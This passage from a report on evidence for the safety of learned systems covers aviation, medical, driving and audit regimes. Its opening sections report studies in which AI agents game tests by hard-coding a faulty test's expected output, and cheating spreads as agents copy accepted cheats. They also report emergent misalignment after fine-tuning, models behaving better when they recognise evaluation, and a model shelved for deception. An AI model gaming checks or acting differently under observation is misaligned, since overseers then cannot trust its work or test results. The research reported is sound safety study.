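The training examples do not even have to be harmful. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes tests of models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. One dataset expressed tastes in art and design, and the other a liking for toilet humour. The experimenters asked each model eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues and collected 150 answers to each question. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which here means roughly how well-intentioned it was. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

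| Training examples | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |

An earlier experiment with malicious code found 4.01%. These shares depend on the judge and the two cut-offs, so the small differences between them mean little. But the shares suggest that a model could be misaligned even if an auditor searched its training examples for malicious content and found none.

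By the 3/*n* bound, about 75 suitable questions would give a tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at this 4% rate. It is harder to know which questions are suitable. Somebody who fine-tunes a model to write code will naturally test it on code, and might run millions of coding tests without asking it about anything else. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, so a few general questions may miss it.

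An auditor with access to a model's internals has more evidence than its answers alone, at least for this kind of failure now that people know about it. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations before the fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would go badly. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that helps predict whether a model will become misaligned. They could also reverse the misalignment by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

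### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and often share their work with other agents. A test of one agent may therefore poorly predict how a team of them behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models.

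Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade code that singled out test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a cheating agent might write a program that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

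Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled each program in the record "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat labelled "accepted". These agents all ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with the same weights.

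Small changes to the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

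In a further experiment, Vaid placed agents in twelve networks of 256 and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the agents then moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. A tester who used only the second problem would have concluded that the networks were honest.

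Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that the record gives agents working code for a test they could not otherwise pass. Probably both play a part, because agents copied identical code much more often when the record called it accepted. Warnings in the team chat were more effective, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. In one setting they reduced cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84.

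The results do not apply to every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models. Most of the experiments used a single model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. It is still unknown how often a first cheat appears in a real company's team of agents.

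Even in this narrow setting, failures were hard to recognise automatically. In the first experiment, other language models checked the programs that Vaid's detector flagged and confirmed only 78% of them as cheats. A revised detector reached at least 99% in the next six experiments.

Testers can set up both a lone agent and a team, but a model that behaves differently because it has recognised a test is harder to deal with. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was under evaluation. If a model behaves better under evaluation, even a large number of tests without failures provides little evidence of how often it will fail in use.

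### What tests can establish

Passing a set of tests only limits the failure rate, but a failed test is direct evidence of a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was permitted to do. The tests could justify stopping the release without settling how the model would behave in every use.

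Testers can also get more out of a clean run than the 3/*n* bound suggests. Jones and colleagues rank their test queries by elicitation probability and look at how the highest one grows as they add more queries. An invented example shows the idea:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query gets a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | measured |
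| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

The measured chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so the exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast assumes that the exponent keeps halving, which gives chances of 10⁻¹ and then 10⁻⁰·⁵. Jones and colleagues often found a regular pattern like this, though the factor varies. They estimate the factor from the ten riskiest queries in the test set. A tester might see no harmful answer in the first 1,000 queries and still have grounds to expect one later.

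Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest query, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is enough to distinguish a risk that will probably appear in the first week from one that may never appear.

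Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test set, but the real deployments they have in mind involve billions of queries. The tester also has to name the behaviour in advance, so this method would not have uncovered emergent misalignment before anyone thought to look for it.

Self-driving cars show that evidence can become much stronger after release. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Such crashes are much more common than deaths alone. Human drivers have about 0.21 per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, so 14 million miles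 without one would have been enough to show an improvement. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. But Waymo collected it while carrying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough to release. It bases that decision on a safety case, a structured argument that combines test results with other evidence about the design. Like any test sample, the data also cover only some conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo says that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow. The 271.3 million miles therefore provide little direct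 evidence about how the cars would handle a winter in Minneapolis.

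## What happened when safety regulators applied software rules to learned systems?

No federal agency in the United States approves a car before it goes on the road, so Waymo could decide for itself when its cars were safe enough to carry passengers. A company that puts a trained model in an airliner needs a regulator's approval first, as do the makers of most medical devices that pose more than a slight risk. Regulators in all three industries wrote their rules before trained models became common and have adapted them in very different ways.

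### Aviation: requirements at every level

The aircraft software standard DO-178C sorts software into five levels by what would happen if it failed, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how many of the standard's objectives a developer has to meet. Developers start with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and refine them into detailed low-level requirements and then into code. At level A, they have to link every layer to the next in both directions. Zietsman notes that code with no requirement behind it counts against the developer even if it works correctly.

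In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to find out where trained models conflict with such rules. It published its review in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). A later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reduces the problem to three gaps:

| Existing standards assume that | With a trained model |
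|---|---|
| engineers work from knowledge they have written down as requirements | the behaviour comes from data |
| people design the software so that other people can understand and audit it | people cannot directly understand the design |
| source code traces to functional requirements | the low-level design, which a machine produced, does not trace directly to functional needs |

These gaps matter less for low-risk software. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) proposes treating the trained model as the low-level requirements, since its additions and multiplications are exact enough for a programmer to turn into code. Nobody can trace the weights back to a high-level requirement, but DO-178C doesn't require that link at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. The paper concludes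 that a network could meet every level D objective under the existing standard, with ordinary tests against written high-level requirements. The argument works because the standard requires little at that level, and the network remains just as hard to understand.

### Two networks and a monitor

At level C, developers do have to account for low-level requirements. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to meet that level with a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the front of an aircraft. If it only showed pilots the signs, it would belong in level D. They put it in level C because they designed it to support cockpit warnings or automatic braking, for example when an aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. A version that helped an aircraft taxi by itself would need level B or A, which they left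 for later work.

The system runs two neural networks side by side. One detects signs in a single pass over the image, while the other picks out places where a sign might be and then examines them. Different people built the two networks in different programming languages and trained them on separate sets of images, one from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other from X-Plane, so that an error in one set would be less likely to affect both networks.

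Each network draws a box around the sign and names its type. A third component, the safety monitor, then compares the two answers. If the networks name different types, or their boxes overlap too little, it marks the output as invalid. It measures the overlap like this:

```
overlap score = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box
```

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. The average on the test images was 0.66. Dmitriev and colleagues set the minimum at 0.32 because they wanted the system to give an answer more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient check on position, since two boxes of the same size score one third and pass even when one is shifted sideways by half its width.

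The team also couldn't link requirements to weights, so as a partial substitute for traceability they linked them to images. Their requirements specify pictures from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day and from various distances and heights. They tagged each image with its conditions, and a tool counted the images for each requirement. In one count of 552 images, 228 show fair weather and only 48 show snow. An auditor can use these counts to see which conditions have little evidence. Even if all 48 snow images were test images and the system passed every one, the 3/*n* bound would only rule out a failure rate in snow above about 6%.

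Dmitriev and colleagues then went through 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They left out those on writing and checking source code, which they considered no harder to meet for a network than for other software.

| How they accounted for the objective | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met it directly | 14 | colleagues reviewed the written requirements |
| Covered it by testing the trained model instead of the final code on aircraft hardware | 4 | checking that test results are correct |
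| Justified it by the two-network architecture | 5 | test coverage of low-level requirements |

Their detailed analysis relies on the architecture for only four objectives. Two concern low-level requirements that nobody can identify in a network or trace to high-level ones, and two concern test coverage. The fifth is probably an analysis of how parts of the program pass data and control to each other, which they left out because ordinary methods can handle it.

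A trained model cannot meet these four objectives, and adding a second network doesn't change that. The second network instead supports the claim that the monitor will usually detect when one network is wrong, which depends on the two rarely making the same mistake. The shared failures that Knight and Leveson found are a reason to doubt this. Dmitriev and colleagues report how closely the two networks' boxes matched, but this doesn't show how often both would misread a sign in the same way. Both networks also learned from simulated images of the same three airports. The second network achieved 100% average precision on its test images, but those were simulated too.

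The result is still useful because it identifies which objectives need a new kind of argument. But it is the team's own assessment, and a regulator might disagree, particularly with the argument that each network needs only level D development because the monitor protects the whole system. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not allow a lower level merely because a model is one part of a larger system. The team would have to persuade EASA that two different networks and a monitor justify an exception.

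### What aviation regulators will consider

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function for a first trial because the pilot makes the decision, which puts the function in level D. The company described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results. The FAA then agreed, in a document called an issue paper, on what evidence would show that the network complies with the existing rules.

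The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins could presumably test the network by running that algorithm on the ground and comparing the answers. A network that recognises objects in camera images has no such algorithm to check it against, so the Collins agreement may be hard to extend to the uses engineers most want neural networks for.

Both agencies are waiting for a general method from the joint committee's standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covers only supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and only if they stop learning before deployment. Developers cannot use the standard if a safety assessment puts the function above level C. The first edition also leaves out cybersecurity and human factors, such as whether pilots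 will trust the system too much.

Within that scope, the draft adds a stage between designing the whole aircraft system and writing its software. Developers set requirements for the data and the model, and check the trained model against them. They must then show that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did on the machines used to train it. Once the model is in the code, DO-178C applies as before.

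The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. As of early December 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The committee doesn't expect to publish its study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until June 2027.

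Even that may not satisfy the FAA, which, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, thinks the draft says too much about how developers build a model and too little about how to evaluate the finished one. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how far the output moves when the input changes slightly, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The retina models from D'Amour and colleagues support this view, because they differed even though the same process produced them.

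EASA, by contrast, started with general rules. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, prompted it to publish NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. This proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

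In the meantime, EASA can approve individual products under special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only models trained by supervised learning before deployment, and none at level A or B. In its guidance, EASA also asks applicants for a numerical bound on how well a model will generalise to new data. Distribution shift makes such a bound difficult to provide, and EASA has sponsored research on practical ways to do so.

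In June 2026 the agency released further draft guidance that goes beyond these limits to cover reinforcement learning and systems that work with little or no human intervention. But EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), on research that ended in 2024, likewise calls for new standards and certification processes made for AI. One of the methods it assesses is run-time assurance, in which a simpler component monitors the model during flight and takes over if it leaves safe limits. This method doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but somebody must be able to define the safe limits, and the simpler component must be able to handle the flight.

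### Medicine: clearance of a fixed version

The FDA clears most moderate-risk medical devices through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The clearance covers the version submitted, and the manufacturer has to submit the device again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

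With hand-written software, the manufacturer can usually work out what a change affects, but retraining a model may alter the result for any patient. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month might need twelve new submissions a year, and the FDA aims to decide on each within 90 days of review. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency noted that the AI devices it had authorised were typically "locked", meaning the model stayed fixed and gave the same result each time for the same input. A locked model is easier to review, but it can't learn from its errors.

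The same discussion paper proposed a solution, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will collect data, retrain and test for each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Zietsman, who compared rules across nine regulated sectors, considers this the closest any of them comes to stating in advance when an approval expires.

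Suppose a company sells a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs from four types of camera, and wants to add a fifth. An invented plan might read:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | accept photographs from one further type of camera |
| Data | 2,000 new photographs, each graded by three specialists |
| Test | detect at least 90% of diseased eyes with the new camera, and no fewer than before with the other four |
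| If the test fails | keep selling the old version |

The company could then release the new version as soon as it passed. If it wanted the model to detect glaucoma as well, it would have to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover that. Under the plan, the FDA approves a procedure for updating the model instead of a single version, with a specification for each permitted change. This works well for improvements a manufacturer can foresee, and it would have caught the problem D'Amour and colleagues found with the fifth camera if the test set was large enough.

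However, a change control plan covers only changes to the device, and distribution shift can make even a locked model less accurate, for instance when a hospital with different patients starts to use it. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect such a decline, which suggests it did not yet have a settled method.

### The Epic sepsis model

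The best-known example of a medical model that performed worse than expected in use never went through FDA clearance. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to many American hospitals, built into that software a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

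Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. With an alert threshold in the range that Epic recommended, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Alert | No alert |
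|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly.

A second measure, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its documents, whereas Wong and colleagues found 63%.

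Part of the difference may come from the definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and doctors' actions to identify sepsis, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. A model that learns to predict when doctors will treat sepsis can do well on Epic's definition by picking up signs that they already suspect it. This was a fault in the specification, and finding it did not require interpreting a neural network. Epic's model was a weighted sum of its inputs, like the lender's printed model, although Epic kept the details secret.

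Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. That is a fair point about how well the model could perform, but many hospitals were relying on a tool that needed local testing, and no rule required them to test it. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and, according to the news site STAT, recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. This should help with differences between hospitals, but it also means that each hospital may have a different model, so a study at one hospital is weaker evidence about the others.

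Hospitals could use the original without FDA clearance because it was unclear whether it was a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, provided that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations for themselves. In guidance published in September 2022, the FDA listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a medical device. The agency authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool for sepsis, in April 2024.

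Since then the agency has become more permissive about decision support in general. In January 2026 it revised its guidance and said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives doctors a single recommendation, where only one option is clinically appropriate. The exemption in the Act still depends on doctors being able to review the reasons for a recommendation. This condition is hard for a large neural network to meet, for the same reasons that the network is hard to audit. If the FDA interpreted the condition loosely, more models could reach patients as Epic's did. The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices, but a doctor who receives no alert may never realise that the software failed, and so may not report it.

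### Cars: standards for the vehicle

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set measurable requirements for equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars to test, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve cars before sale.

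These standards didn't obstruct trained models, because they contain almost nothing about how a car is driven. Federal rules covered the vehicle, and states tested and licensed the driver. Driving software does the driver's job but comes as part of the vehicle. Neither set of rules was designed to assess it, so a self-driving car could meet every federal standard and still drive badly.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

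| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | changed the classification again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back its response for one second |
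| 0.2 | sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

The car was roughly 350 feet away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour when the software first detected her. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It tracked her for several seconds as she moved steadily across the road, but repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or travel along a lane.

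Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms. The car covered more than 60 feet during the delay. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

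The unstable classifications may have come from a trained model, but people chose to have the system discard the tracking history, delay its response and ignore pedestrians outside crosswalks. An auditor using ordinary methods could have questioned all three decisions. A requirement such as "the car must brake for a person anywhere on the road" would have exposed the last one before any test drive. As with the Therac-25, much of the danger came from the requirements and from the removal of an independent safeguard.

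The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. At the time, companies could choose whether to send NHTSA an assessment of their own safety. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these assessments and evaluate them, which would have given an outsider a reason to look at Uber's decisions before the crash.

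NHTSA chose a lighter measure in 2021, when it ordered companies to report certain crashes. In September 2025 it announced plans to amend standards that assume a human driver, including those for gear selectors and windscreen wipers. Such changes make it easier to sell a car without manual controls, but they don't set any test of how well its software drives.

### Where each regime stopped

Regulators differed on who bears the risk when nobody can fully check a model. Aviation agencies leave it with the manufacturer, who cannot use the model in the most critical functions until someone finds an acceptable form of evidence. The FDA accepts planned changes to a model it has reviewed, but its authority doesn't cover some influential software, which hospitals must judge for themselves. On American roads, companies judge their own models, and the public bears much of the risk until a crash or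 defect gives NHTSA a reason to act.

Aviation's approach is the safest of the three, and it is easiest to follow in aviation because airliners already fly safely with conventional software. A regulator that applied the same rule to self-driving cars would have kept Waymo off the road, and there would be no evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But this is a weak defence of how the United States treated Uber in 2018, because NHTSA could have required an outside review of the braking delay and the software's failure to account for jaywalking pedestrians without demanding proof that the whole system was safe.

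## Did audits designed for algorithms close the gap?

While regulators adapted rules written for other products, researchers designed audits for algorithms. In the simplest kind, an auditor with black-box access sends a system inputs for which she already knows the right answers, then compares its error rates for different groups of people. She can do this without reading the weights or getting the company's help.

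### Gender Shades

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold these services to software developers. None of the three companies said what data it had trained on or reported its accuracy on existing test sets. Those test sets would have revealed little anyway. In the two that *Gender Shades* examined, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a service could do badly on everyone else and still get a good score.

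They therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the choice of countries gave a roughly even split between darker and lighter skin. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the portraits to the three services in April and May 2017 and counted the wrong answers:

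| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A company that published only the last column could have called its product ready for sale. Splitting the results by only gender or only skin type would also have understated the problem. IBM's service was wrong about 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

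The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistently lit and included people of many skin types. The pattern was the same, and Microsoft's service misclassified only darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru could see only the services' outputs, so they could not establish the cause. They suggested that darker skin may correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

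The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public learned their names. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to about 17% at IBM, from 34.5% to about 4% at Face++ and from 20.8% to about 1.5% at Microsoft. The companies had not received the portraits, so they could not have trained their models on them.

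Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. These high error rates fit the idea that public naming pushed the other three companies to act, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown whether they had improved too. All these figures describe products from 2017 and 2018 and don't show how the companies' current products perform.

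Few audits have such a clear effect, and this one had unusual advantages. Anyone could buy access to the services, each photograph had an accepted answer, and the auditors could work out the groups themselves. The lender's auditor has none of these advantages. She also couldn't tell from outside that a model penalised people in the south until after it had refused them loans.

### An audit by the company's own staff

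Raji and colleagues designed their 2020 framework around those last two problems. Outside auditors saw only a model's outputs, because companies protected their training data and earlier versions as trade secrets, and they usually arrived after the product had harmed someone. Employees can see everything and can recommend dropping a project before launch. The framework has five stages, each with its own documents:

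| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | find out who built what, interview them and list possible failures | map of the people involved, interview findings, start of a failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | gather the developers' records and note what is missing | checklist, datasheet for the training data, "model card" on the model's uses and performance |
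| Testing | try to make the system fail | test results, chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | compare the results with the company's principles and decide what to do | plan for fixing problems, design history file, summary report |

The failure analysis and the design history file come from aerospace and medical devices. Together, the documents should let a later reader reconstruct why the company made each important decision.

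Raji and colleagues work through audits for two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that the booth may ignore people who express themselves differently, including some autistic people. The company could respond by using more varied training data and turning the smile trigger off by default. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. Here the auditors might recommend cancelling the project, a recommendation no outside auditor could make in time.

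These audits have a weaker standard than R1 to R5, because the auditors check a product against the company's own AI principles, such as "justice" or "safety". Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague, and they don't specify how similar a model's error rates for two groups must be before an auditor should accept it. The auditors also work for the company, so they have an interest in the result. The paper explains how to run such an audit, but both clients are fictional, so it offers no evidence that the audit prevents harm.

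### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of that group the tool selects, divided by the share for the group it selects most often. Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants:

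| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |

As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In this example, the selection rate is 25% for women and 30% for men, so the ratio for women is 0.83. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.83. The problem appears only in the combined groups, so the city requires ratios for combinations of sex and race as well as for each alone.

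The calculation is simple and anyone can repeat it from the published counts, but it leaves out a lot. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1, so a good result doesn't mean the tool can recognise a good employee. The required ratios don't cover age or disability. The law also sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

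Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, which the paper calls "null compliance". Nearly all of the published audits had ratios above 0.8. Most tools may score that well, but employers with bad results also had an obvious reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

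In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three quarters of those calls never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one that appeared to break the law. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

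New York relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software, but job candidates can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about. The city also let employers decide whether the law covered them and seldom checked. Most of what went wrong had little to do with machine learning.

### Five audits of DNA software

Stricter enforcement wouldn't help if the audits demanded too little. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in software that American crime laboratories use to analyse mixed DNA, such as DNA from a shoe several people have worn. The software estimates how much more probable the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if a stranger had. Courts have accepted this estimate as evidence, and the developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say it has been used in more than 690,000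 cases worldwide.

Each laboratory has to test the software before using it. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, describes what these tests should include, and Jin and colleagues treat the tests as audits. Their main purpose is to find the kinds of sample for which the software is reliable enough. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

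Jin and colleagues compared the standard with the five test reports they could find in a public repository, all of them about STRmix. They judged that all five complied under the most generous reading of the requirements. Yet none of the testers used the errors they found to rule out any kind of sample.

The reports had other gaps. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and this is easy to get wrong. In one New York City test, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the resulting errors would have favoured a guilty suspect. Two other laboratories avoided this problem by giving the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. Maryland's state police tested 17 five-person mixtures, too few to rule out an error rate of about one in six even if every result had been correct.

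The laboratories also rarely stated in advance how many errors they would accept. Maryland found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors, and concluded that it had performed "as expected". A New York report describes false matches as "not a failure of STRmix". Neither conclusion could be shown to be wrong, because no limit on errors had been stated.

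ASB 018 permits all this. It defines validation as a check against "predetermined specifications" but doesn't require laboratories to write any. Laboratories are to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong guess about the number of contributors, but a single paragraph might be enough for either. The standard also doesn't specify who must do the testing, and STRmix's developers did most of the work on at least one report.

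The case is limited evidence because it covers only five reports, and about a hundred American laboratories probably have them. Three of the five were older than the standard and only one claimed to meet it, so Jin and colleagues were measuring what the standard would allow. A stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. But the three older reports suggest that laboratories could comply without changing anything they already did.

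DNA software is closer to a conventional statistical program than to a neural network, and its inputs and outputs have clear meanings. If auditors can miss the point of an audit with DNA software, they could miss it more easily with a large trained model.

### How much an auditor needs to see

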